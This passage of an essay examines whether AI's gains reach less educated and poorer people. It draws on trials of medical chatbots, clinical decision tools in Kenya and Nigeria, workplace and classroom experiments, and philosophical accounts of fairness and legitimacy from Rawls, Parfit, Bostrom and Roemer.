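The larger drop in accuracy came between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than half as many final answers included one. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

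The models caused some of the failures. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but a doctor would have asked the second whether theirs did too.

Educated people might lose less, because they may know better which symptoms to mention and how to judge the suggestions. Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, but the tests of its effect are in a supplement, not the article. KFF found that Americans with a college degree or a high income were more confident that they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, but it did not test whether they could.

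The trial has other limits. Participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The control group could use a good free health website in their own language. A chatbot might be a bigger improvement for someone without such a site.

### Tests of newer models

The trial's models date from 2024, and participants used them between August and October of that year. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI responded that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions and that it has retired the one in the trial. The current models very likely have better medical knowledge, but GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case. The bigger question is whether newer models are better at drawing out the facts from users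 and getting their advice across.

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from written cases. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. In 52% of emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The format of such tests may exaggerate the problem. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that 2026 models judged urgency better when messages read like a patient's own rather than like an exam question.

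Neither test involved real users, and work by Bean and colleagues suggests that such tests are unreliable. When they repeated their experiment with an AI model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did well on different cases. A new trial with ordinary people and a 2026 model would be much more informative than another set of written cases.

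### Chatbots that ask the questions

A chatbot may be more useful if the patient doesn't have to lead the conversation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with their history and a possible diagnosis. The trial included 2,069 patients or relatives caring for them. About 15% had no more than a primary school education, and 37% earned less than 2,000 yuan a month.

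Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for people who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for people who had not. PreA users also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Help from staff made no difference to these results. PreA saved time at every level of education and income, which is the most direct evidence from these trials that a medical chatbot can work for people with little schooling.

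PreA avoids both points where information was lost in the Oxford trial, because the chatbot chooses the questions and a specialist interprets the answers. The patient only has to converse for about three and a half minutes. This fits the earlier argument that technologies help less educated people more when they replace effort instead of demanding it.

But shorter consultations don't necessarily mean better health, and Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference in the diagnoses or treatments that doctors recorded. The comparison also favored PreA, because doctors in the control group received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

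Another option is to teach people to use chatbots better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces a health chatbot, half of them with short video lessons on how to use it. Those who got the lessons scored 2.95 for awareness of their health needs, compared with 2.34 for the others. The lessons helped people aged 40 and over twice as much as younger people. But the lessons raised scores by 0.73 points in towns and cities and by 0.53 in the countryside, so they may have widened the gap between urban and rural people. Everyone in the trial had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it was better than ordinary care.

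Lessons can also teach people when not to ask AI for health advice. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, studied 592 Australians without a university education. Those who watched a short animation were less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions than those who saw images, scoring 2.42 against 2.69 on a five-point scale. The difference is small, and what people intend to ask may not match what they ask when they are worried. Because the study included no graduates, it can't show whether such lessons narrow the education gap.

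### AI for health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

Patients can also benefit from AI without using it, if it advises the person treating them. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, so health workers with less training provide much of the care. Michigan Public (2026) describes one, Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She says an AI tool that checks her work helped her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

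The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. It reads a clinical officer's notes during the visit and warns her if something looks wrong. An earlier non-randomised study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 clinics in the same network, Penda Health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45%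 lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on treatment failure in either direction, but not a modest benefit.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The tool might have helped more if officers had followed its warnings more often. The experts judged about 92% of a sample of its most serious warnings to be safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only a fifth of them.

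A Nigerian study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to be careful about better records. It involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, read an AI model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The doctor provided the treatment, so the AI could not harm anyone.

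The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes later preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. A plan can look better on paper because it is more complete and consistent, even if the health worker missed an important symptom. The experts in Kenya also judged written records, so their ratings may overstate how much care improved.

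The Nigerian health workers had the same trouble as the participants in Oxford. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but they picked the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's.

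Both studies took place in private clinics with better support than many public ones. AI might help more where care is worse, or it might do more harm there because no doctor is nearby to catch its mistakes. Neither article includes education or income in its main description of the patients, so it is unknown whether poorer patients gained as much as others.

The Kenyan tool is at least cheap enough for poor clinics, since its model costs about 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, the model costs about $8 for each failure it prevents, not counting the clinics' computers and staff. But the true number could be zero, and the researchers note that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

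## Who gains when people learn and work with AI

A new call-centre worker doesn't yet know which questions to ask to find out why a customer's internet has failed. If AI suggests them, she may do almost as well as a colleague with ten years' experience, who gains little because he already knew them. But AI makes mistakes, and people who know a subject are better at spotting them and at asking for what they need. So the least skilled people might gain most from AI, or those who are already skilled might.

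Suppose a novice writes reports worth 40 points and an expert writes reports worth 70. If AI can write a 75-point report by itself and both hand it in, the gap disappears. If AI instead raises each person's score by half, they reach 60 and 105, and the gap grows from 30 points to 45.

### The first workplace experiments

In most early studies, novices gained the most from AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise four of the best-known studies in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

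| Who used AI | Average effect | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| 444 professionals doing writing tasks | Better and faster work | People who wrote worse without AI |
| 758 management consultants | 12% more tasks completed, 25% faster | Weaker consultants (43%, against 17% for the top half) |
| 5,172 customer-support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour | New or less skilled agents (30–34%) |
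| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

A trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya found the opposite. Researchers gave some of them a GPT-4 mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. The mentor made no difference on average, but revenue rose by over 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by about 8% among those whose businesses had been doing badly. The economist Imas reports in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that both groups got similar advice. The struggling owners asked about harder and more open-ended problems, where the advice helped them less.

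Imas thinks this explains why the results differ. In most of the early experiments, someone else had chosen a task that AI could do well. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves what to ask.

### The education gap in Argentina

Companies tend to hire people with similar schooling for the same job, so experiments inside companies provide little evidence about the gap between more and less educated people. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but had either not started a further course or completed less than half of one. The more educated group had completed more than half of one.

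Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria. They had to work out the cause from a short report and reply with a solution. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant running on GPT-4.1.

Cruces and colleagues measured the results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, a rise of one SD moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 84% of it. Without AI, the more educated people scored 0.55 SD higher than the less educated. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.24 SD and the more educated group's by 0.83 SD, which cut the gap to 0.14 SD, about a quarter of its original size.

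The participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better (0.17 SD) than those who had not, so they had learned something and not just copied its answers. But they were still 0.20 SD behind the more educated people who had used it.

Effort affected what people learned more than what they produced. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies even with little effort, but did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard at the task. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how hard to work.

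The experiment also made AI unusually easy to use. The researchers had loaded the boss's report into the assistant and offered a short tutorial, so participants did not have to work out what the AI needed to know. About a third of the eligible people who started the experiment did not finish it. Sharp and colleagues add that the levelling effect was found in studies of AI as a tool, and may not last once AI agents run whole projects with little human help.

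### Knowing what to ask and check

Skill in using AI is separate from skill in the subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, gave 179 American undergraduates, mostly engineers, three days to learn about machine learning. Students who could use ChatGPT learned more on average than those with other resources. Their ability to question the model, filter its answers and check them predicted how much they gained, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. A map of the main concepts made the results less unequal, which suggests that some students mainly needed help deciding what to ask.

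These results partly support the diligence view, since checking answers takes effort. They also suggest that AI could create a new divide that doesn't match the old one between good and bad students.

In other studies, people with more expertise in the subject gained more. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers, and those early in their careers benefited little. This conflicts with the earlier experiments on developers, but the study observed people who had chosen to use AI, and experienced developers may have chosen better uses for it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without AI, but did not do the same for junior lawyers.

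*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users typically decided what to do and left the agent to work out how. The more a user knew about the subject, the more work the agent did for each instruction. But experts may have given it bigger jobs, so the data don't show that expertise caused the difference.

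In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined many studies and estimated that AI raises productivity by 17% on average, with wide variation. They found some evidence that the effects are larger in experiments than in studies without random assignment. This fits Imas's explanation, because experimenters tend to choose suitable tasks and make sure people use the AI.

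AI seems to help weaker workers more than skilled ones when somebody has already chosen a suitable task and supplied the facts. Skilled people have the advantage when users must do this themselves or catch the model's mistakes. Most of these studies used models that are now more than a year old. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but people will also give them harder tasks, where mistakes are more difficult to spot.

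### AI that explains and AI that does the work

Students can hand in better work with AI but learn less. In Türkiye, about 1,000 high school students practised maths with GPT-4. Those who used it as an ordinary chatbot did better in practice, but in an exam without AI they scored 17% worse than students who had practised without it. A version that gave teacher-written hints and withheld the answers reduced the harm.

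American undergraduates did better with ordinary chatbots in Contractor and Reyes' trial. The researchers gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use AI. All then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who scored 56.3%. A week later, the lead had narrowed to 3.9 points.

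Most of the students who used AI mainly asked it to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays than the students without AI, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write alone. That 9% is probably fewer than ten people. They also chose to use AI this way, so they may already have been less interested in learning.

The AI Hub for Education, a project at Stanford University, had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June 2026. Its review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), identified only 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when AI helped them understand new material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The review found little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students.

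The few trials that do report results by starting level disagree. The table shows five that Walker and colleagues include.

| Where and who | What the AI did | Average effect | Who gained or lost most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils | Guided pairs of pupils through maths, with a teacher | Scores up 0.26 SD | Pupils already better at maths gained more |
| Taiwan, 770 pupils | Chose the order of programming exercises | Scores up 0.15 SD | Beginners and pupils at lower-tier schools gained more |
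| Germany and the Netherlands, university students | Answered any question while they learned to program | None | Students who knew little beforehand fell further behind |
| United States, 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils | Suggested to tutors what to say during maths lessons | More pupils mastered the topic | Pupils of weaker tutors gained most |
| Türkiye, 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils | Helped teachers with planning and other tasks when asked | None | Pupils of weaker teachers did worse |

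In the last two rows, the American tool gave tutors a specific suggestion when they needed it, while Turkish teachers had to decide what to ask for and whether the result was good enough. The teachers mostly used the materials with little revision. This fits the earlier argument that technologies narrow gaps when they replace effort and skill instead of demanding more. But the two trials differed in many other ways, and Walker and colleagues caution that the trials can't show which difference mattered.

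The Sierra Leone result is harder to fit into this pattern. Pupils had a teacher, a partner and a tool designed to guide them, and the stronger ones still gained more. A school system could raise its average with such a tool while widening the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more hopeful about the average effect. He reviewed 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and judged 49 broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. He found almost the same share of positive results, 9 out of 14, among studies whose researchers had publicly registered their plans beforehand, which is some evidence that the overall pattern isn't due to researchers publishing only good news.

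Fourteen studies are too few to settle the matter, and there are reasons to distrust summaries of research in this field. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses that found serious flaws peer reviewers had missed.

Deming also thinks self-control matters. He expects some students to do their own thinking first and then ask AI for criticism, but many more to need a teacher's help to use it well. Imas cites an Anthropic analysis which found that in 47% of students' conversations with Claude, the students asked for an answer or finished work with little further discussion. If diligent students use AI as a tutor and others use it to finish their homework, giving both the same model could widen the gap in what they know while narrowing the gap in their homework marks.

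### Who chooses to use it

Researchers give AI to the people in their experiments, but elsewhere people have to take it up themselves, and those who do tend to be better off already. Imas describes a study of 18,000 Danish workers, which used tax records and found that those who took up ChatGPT had been earning more before it existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it for work. However, adoption did not favor the advantaged in every respect, since workers with less experience were more likely to use it.

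Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a panel of 12,224 Americans twice over a year and found that people with a college education and higher incomes were more likely to use language models. Across countries, use of Claude also rises with national income, according to Imas, and the countries that adopted it first have stayed ahead.

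*Rich more likely to use AI study finds* describes another study, in which Sai Wang and colleagues analysed Pew Research Center data on 10,087 American adults and found that AI use was more closely linked to education than to income. The Phoenix Center points out that the data are from 2022 and that the question about use had no answer option for people who never used AI. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the study mostly describes AI inside everyday products, such as film recommendations, and is weaker evidence about chatbots.

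Unequal adoption can cancel the levelling effect found in experiments. In the Argentine trial, AI helped less educated people about one and a half times as much as more educated people (1.24 ÷ 0.83). If adopters in each group gain as much as that group did in the trial, the gap narrows only when less educated people are more than about two-thirds as likely as more educated people to use AI.

The two groups may not be equally likely to use AI. In the Pew survey on health advice, the least educated group was about half as likely as college graduates to use chatbots (23% against 44%). At those rates, the 0.55 SD gap would grow to about 0.63 SD. This is only an illustration, since it applies results from a business task in Argentina to health advice in the United States. But it shows how AI could help less educated users more and still widen the gap between the two groups as a whole.

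### Gains that depend on being ahead

Philosophers argued about unequal gains in thinking long before chatbots. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg discussed drugs, brain implants, education and software as ways to improve people's minds. One objection was that intelligence is a positional good, meaning that its value to a person depends on having more of it than others. If that were its only value, making everyone smarter would leave no one better off.

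Bostrom and Sandberg replied that intelligence is only partly positional. A better memory can help someone win a promotion at a colleague's expense, but it also helps her remember her friends' birthdays, and nobody loses from that. Allen Buchanan made a similar argument in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He treated literacy as an early cognitive enhancement that becomes more useful to each reader as other people learn to write. But a society organised around reading shuts out people who can't read, so Buchanan wanted valuable enhancements to spread quickly.

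Learning to read a contract is an example of the first kind of gain. Suppose AI teaches a tenant enough to notice that her landlord has wrongly charged her £400. She is £400 better off, even if her richer neighbour learned the same thing a year ago. His learning it first didn't cost her anything, though she may have lost money during the year she waited.

Now suppose they both want the same flat, and the landlord will accept the higher bid. If AI helps the neighbour predict what she will offer, he can bid slightly more. She loses the flat even though her bid is as good as it would have been without AI.

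A hypothetical example based on the Argentine results can show how much this matters. A less educated and a more educated person compete for one job, and the employer hires whoever writes the better reply to the boss's email. The table uses the trial's average scores and assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a spread of one SD.

| Who has AI | Less educated person's average score | More educated person's average score | Chance that the less educated person gets the job |
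|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.55 | 35% |
| Only the more educated person | 0 | 1.38 | 16% |
| Both | 1.24 | 1.38 | 46% |
| Only the less educated person | 1.24 | 0.55 | 69% |

If only the more educated person has AI, the less educated person's work is as good as before, but her chance of getting the job falls by more than half. If both have AI, her chance is higher than if neither had it. If she gets AI a year later, she still won't have that job, and she may also have missed the experience and pay that would have come with it.

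The table changes when the work itself is what matters, as when both people are writing to solve problems in their own businesses. The less educated person then scores 0 without AI and 1.24 with it, whether or not the other person has AI. If she gets AI late, she loses only the benefits she would have had in the meantime.

Many activities both produce something useful and rank the people who do them. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, discuss the argument that computer help is cheating in chess, because the game tests unaided thinking, but welcome in science, because the aim is knowledge. They accept this only in part, since universities also use papers to decide whom to hire. A paper written with AI's help can be useful to every reader and also help its author get a job that a rival would otherwise have got.

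Competition can also use up much of the gain. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers who adopt AI early publish more, but then everyone submits more papers and journals accept a smaller share of them. Junior academics at less prestigious universities suffer most. They may have to use AI just to keep their place, and spend time writing more papers instead of better ones.

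AI agents could make more of life competitive in this way. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to bid and negotiate directly with each other, so that the side with the weaker agent gets worse terms. Even reading a contract would then be partly competitive. An AI model that finds an unfair fee in today's lease may miss one that the landlord's better model has carefully hidden, so the tenant would need an agent good enough to keep up with the landlord's.

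## Whether unequal gains would make AI development illegitimate

A tenant who loses a flat because her neighbour has a better AI agent could complain that the outcome is unfair, and also that nobody gave the agent's developer the right to change how people compete for housing. Whether unfair gains can take away a developer's right to build AI depends on the source of that right, and there are at least four views of where it comes from.

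### Everyone bears the risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They point out that she would share the danger if someone built superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. They think building it could carry a risk of human extinction. Since she would face that risk without having agreed to it, they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well.

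People who harm others can often compensate them afterwards, but not if the victim is dead. If AI killed everyone, there would be no survivors to compensate either. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider compensating people for the risk itself.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing the girl, who would otherwise live another 60 years. She can be compensated only if she survives, so she breaks even if AI then adds about seven months to her life (0.01 × 60 ÷ 0.99 = 0.61 years). If the risk is 10%, she needs almost seven years. A rich American could gain 30 years from the same technology without making the bargain worse for her. The argument therefore requires a minimum gain for her but doesn't limit the gap between them. She also has to receive that gain while she is alive.

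Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposed a broader common good principle, that people should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, include a similar one. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, Conn (2018) asked several researchers about the Asilomar principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene summed up its message to whoever gets powerful AI first as "It's not yours."

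The Asilomar wording, "as many people as possible", is weaker than "everybody". The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that it treats ethics as adding up benefits, which could permit severe harm to a few people for the sake of the rest. The argument from shared risk avoids this problem because each person who faces the risk has their own claim.

A harder objection is that paying people for a risk doesn't mean they agreed to it. A factory that gives nearby families a 1% chance of dying can't make that acceptable by sending them money they never asked for. Bostrom and colleagues can reply that they discuss consent, participation and accountability separately, so sharing the benefits is only part of what they want. They also warn against applying their principle too strictly. A company that has to pay for every risk it creates, but can't charge for all the good it does, may give up on useful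 inventions.

If AI made the world rich enough, sharing the gains would take only a small share of its output. In one scenario, the world economy grows to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, and 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent health care. In 2017, 5% would have come to only about $530 a person.

Governments may not need to arrange the sharing of AI's benefits if markets already spread them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries. But people without a phone or a reliable connection can't use them, so they may have to wait for products developed with AI, such as vaccines.

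### What the worst-off get

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own class or talents. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they would accept his difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if these work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

Bostrom and colleagues think people are partly in this position with AI, because nobody knows for sure who will build superintelligence. Someone who might end up with nothing has reason to agree in advance to share. Greene told the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, that it is best to settle on the common good before anyone has a strong selfish interest in ignoring it. Such an agreement gets harder to reach as it becomes clearer which companies are ahead.

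Suppose a new treatment would reach the rich ten years before the poor. The difference principle compares this with every other workable way of introducing it, such as these hypothetical ones:

| Policy | Rich people get it | Poor people get it |
|---|---|---|
| No sales until everyone can have it | Year 15 | Year 15 |
| Sales at whatever price companies choose | Year 0 | Year 10 |
| Sales with a tax that pays for poor patients | Year 0 | Year 6 |
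| A public programme for everyone | Year 4 | Year 4 |

Unrestricted sales are better for the poor than a ban, but that isn't enough to justify them. Under Rawls's principle, the public programme is the best option if it is workable, even though the rich would wait four years. If it isn't workable, the tax is the best option. A ten-year head start is acceptable only if nothing would get the treatment to the poor sooner.

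This stretches Rawls's theory, which he designed for a society's main institutions, not for a single medicine. His definition of the worst-off also fits poorly because it ignores health. According to Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Rawls suggested counting either everyone with no more income and wealth than a typical unskilled worker, or everyone below half the median. A healthy cleaner would then count as worst-off, but a dying banker would not.

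Critics also object that the principle gives the worst-off too much weight. If one policy got the treatment to the poor a week sooner but made everyone else wait ten more years, the principle would favour that policy. Rawls replied that he didn't mean the principle to apply to such abstract possibilities.

People who find that unconvincing can adopt a milder view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Priority View in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On this view, helping someone matters more the worse off she is, but large enough benefits to other people can still outweigh hers. Even if a week for a poor patient counted as much as two weeks for anyone else, that weighting would not justify a ten-year wait.

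### Who authorised it

On a procedural view, the right to decide comes mainly from how someone got power and how others can challenge it. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, gives one of the best-known accounts. As GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* summarises it, legitimate power has to meet three conditions:

1. It follows the established rules.
2. The powerful and the people under them share beliefs that justify those rules.
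3. There is evidence that the people under the power consent to it.

Suppose a company offers its best medical model only to approved hospitals. If no law forbids this, the company is following the rules. It is less clear whether shared beliefs support the policy, since patients may agree that safety justifies limits but not that a private company should set them. Consent is even harder to show, because patients never voted on the policy and using the company's free chatbot hardly counts as agreeing to it.

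On this view, a developer could have the right to proceed even with very unequal gains if the public had authorised it and the people left out could challenge its decisions. Without those conditions, it could lack that right even if everyone gained equally. The American government's preview scheme does badly by this standard because the public can't challenge a threshold that officials keep secret.

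A fair procedure can produce a terrible result. For example, a parliament could vote, after an open debate, never to fund a life-saving drug for the poor. Beetham's second condition allows outcomes to count, because people share beliefs about what power is for as well as who should hold it. If citizens believe their health service exists to treat people according to need, such a vote would be hard to justify to them.

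It is less clear whose consent counts. The girl in Azerbaijan can't vote in an American election, however much the result affects her. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries to take part in decisions about AI governance. They also warn that powerful states could use access to AI to pressure weaker ones. If a poor country accepts unfavourable terms because it badly needs an AI model, its agreement is weak evidence of consent.

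AI could also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a system so persuasive that it could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own. Superintelligence may also call for faster decisions than public consultation usually allows. They suggest that governments could either learn to decide faster or slow development down.

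### When stopping early access helps nobody

Suppose a new treatment raises rich people's life expectancy from 80 to 100 but doesn't reach the poor, whose life expectancy is 70. Banning the treatment would shrink the gap from 30 years to 10, but the rich would lose an average of 20 years and the poor would gain nothing.

Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is an argument against the belief that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because of its effects. If everyone who could see went blind, inequality in eyesight would disappear. Someone who holds that belief has to call this an improvement in one way, even though it helps nobody.

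Many egalitarians reply that they also care about people's wellbeing, so they would still think the change worse overall. Parfit answers in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that it is implausible to call the change better in any way. Temkin thinks egalitarians can resist the objection (*Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*). One common defence is that an outcome can be better in some way without being better for anyone, as when a wrongdoer gets the punishment he deserves. Parfit accepts that this is possible but denies that making everyone equally badly off is an example. He concludes that the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive.

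The dispute between people who value equality and people who give priority to the worse off hardly matters for policy, because both would normally oppose a ban that helped nobody. They may also agree when equality does help someone. In one of Parfit's examples, half the world has a wellbeing level of 100 and the other half has 200, and the alternative is for everyone to have 140. Both sides could prefer the alternative because the worse-off half would gain 40, even though the average would fall from 150 to 140.

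The important question is whether stopping early access would help anyone. It could help people who compete with the early users, as the example of two applicants for one job showed. If doses or chips are scarce, a rich buyer may also be taking some that a poorer person could have used.

Early access to longer life could do political harm too. Blake worries that rich people who expected to live to 160 would stop seeing the poor as people like themselves. Rich and poor now share milestones such as turning 50, which help them understand each other's lives, but turning 50 would mean something different to a person with 110 years left than to one with 30. Blake thinks this would make people less willing to listen to their fellow citizens, though he doesn't consider it a decisive reason to reject the therapies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that death is one of the main ways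 power changes hands, so longer lives could help dictators stay in power.

On the other hand, early buyers may help poorer people by paying for development. Suppose a company spends $2 billion developing a treatment that costs $100 per patient to make. If 20,000 rich patients pay $100,100 each in the first year, they cover the full development cost, and the company can then charge everyone else $100. If it had to charge $100 from the start, it would never recover its investment and probably wouldn't develop the treatment.

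On these numbers, though, the argument justifies a head start of one year, not ten. The company might answer that nine out of ten such projects fail, so each success has to earn $20 billion, which would take ten years at the same rate of sales. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. A company also doesn't have to cut its price once it has recovered its costs. American patients paid much less for statins only after cheaper generics had spread. A government could instead pay for the research, so that nobody would have to pay the high early price.

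### Are gains that follow diligence fair?

Many people would object less to unequal gains if the gains went to those who had worked for them. But the evidence on adherence showed that people with less education or harder jobs may find the same treatment harder to follow. The economist John Roemer has proposed a way to account for this.

In a Boston Review essay, Roemer divides the causes of people's outcomes into circumstances, which they can't control, and choices, which they can. Society first lists the circumstances it thinks matter, such as occupation, sex and ethnicity, and then groups people who share them. He judges a person's effort by her rank within her group.

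Roemer imagines a 60-year-old professor who has smoked for 8 years and a 60-year-old steelworker who has smoked for 30. If each has smoked for the median number of years for their group, Roemer considers them equally responsible for their smoking. The steelworker can't control how much other steelworkers smoke, but their smoking shows how hard it is for someone in his position not to smoke. If the public pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should also pay for the steelworker's.

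The same method can rank two patients differently even when they follow their treatment equally well. Dana works at a desk, Will works nights in a warehouse, and each takes 80% of the prescribed doses. The table shows adherence among five patients in each group.

| Position in the group | Desk workers | Warehouse workers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 99% | 90% |
| Second highest | 95% | **80% (Will)** |
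| Middle | 90% | 60% |
| Second lowest | **80% (Dana)** | 50% |
| Lowest | 70% | 40% |

Will does better than three of the other four warehouse workers, while Dana does better than only one of the other desk workers. On Roemer's measure, Will has made as much effort as the desk worker who takes 95% of her doses, and Dana has made as much as the warehouse worker who takes 50%.

Suppose an AI health service gives a bonus to everyone who takes at least 90% of their doses. Three of the five desk workers would get it, but only one of the five warehouse workers. If the service rewarded the top two in each group instead, Will would get the bonus too. More broadly, Roemer's main aim is for people at the same rank in different groups to have outcomes as similar as possible, while those who try harder within a group still do better. Here that might mean giving warehouse workers monthly injections or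 a drug with milder side effects.

The result depends heavily on which circumstances researchers list. If Will's colleague who takes 40% of his doses also looks after a sick parent, leaving that out makes his missed doses look like laziness. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, acknowledges that researchers will mistake unmeasured circumstances for effort, and so underestimate how much inequality is due to circumstances. Better data reduce this error. With Sweden's records, for example, researchers can distinguish more than a thousand groups.

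Roemer lets each society decide which circumstances to count, and he expects the United States to count fewer than Sweden. This makes the method usable where people disagree about free will, but it also lets a society make a health gap look fair by refusing to count night work as a circumstance.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels object that judging how responsible people are is intrusive and demeaning. Roemer replies that doctors needn't ask patients about this. He imagines a country where rich and poor people get cancer but only poor people get tuberculosis. The health ministry can give everyone with the same disease the same treatment and still help the poor by spending more on tuberculosis. If it needs private details to plan its budget, it can collect them from a small random sample.

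Even with a good list, some people will do badly because of their own choices. The economist Marc Fleurbaey worries that Roemer's approach could be too harsh on them. The philosopher Christine Sypnowich, in Boston Review's *Equality Matters*, objects that equal opportunity is compatible with large inequalities in health, and would rather ask whether people are flourishing. Roemer replies that how much redistribution his theory implies depends on the goals a society sets.

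The theory is more demanding for children, because Roemer doesn't hold them responsible for their behaviour until some age in adolescence, perhaps 16. If a diligent 12-year-old learns from an AI tutor while her classmate uses it to finish his homework, Roemer would count the whole resulting gap as circumstance. But he wouldn't take the tutor away from her to close it, since he rejects taxing parents who read to their children and would rather pay for more adults to read to other children.

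### From unjust gains to an illegitimate decision

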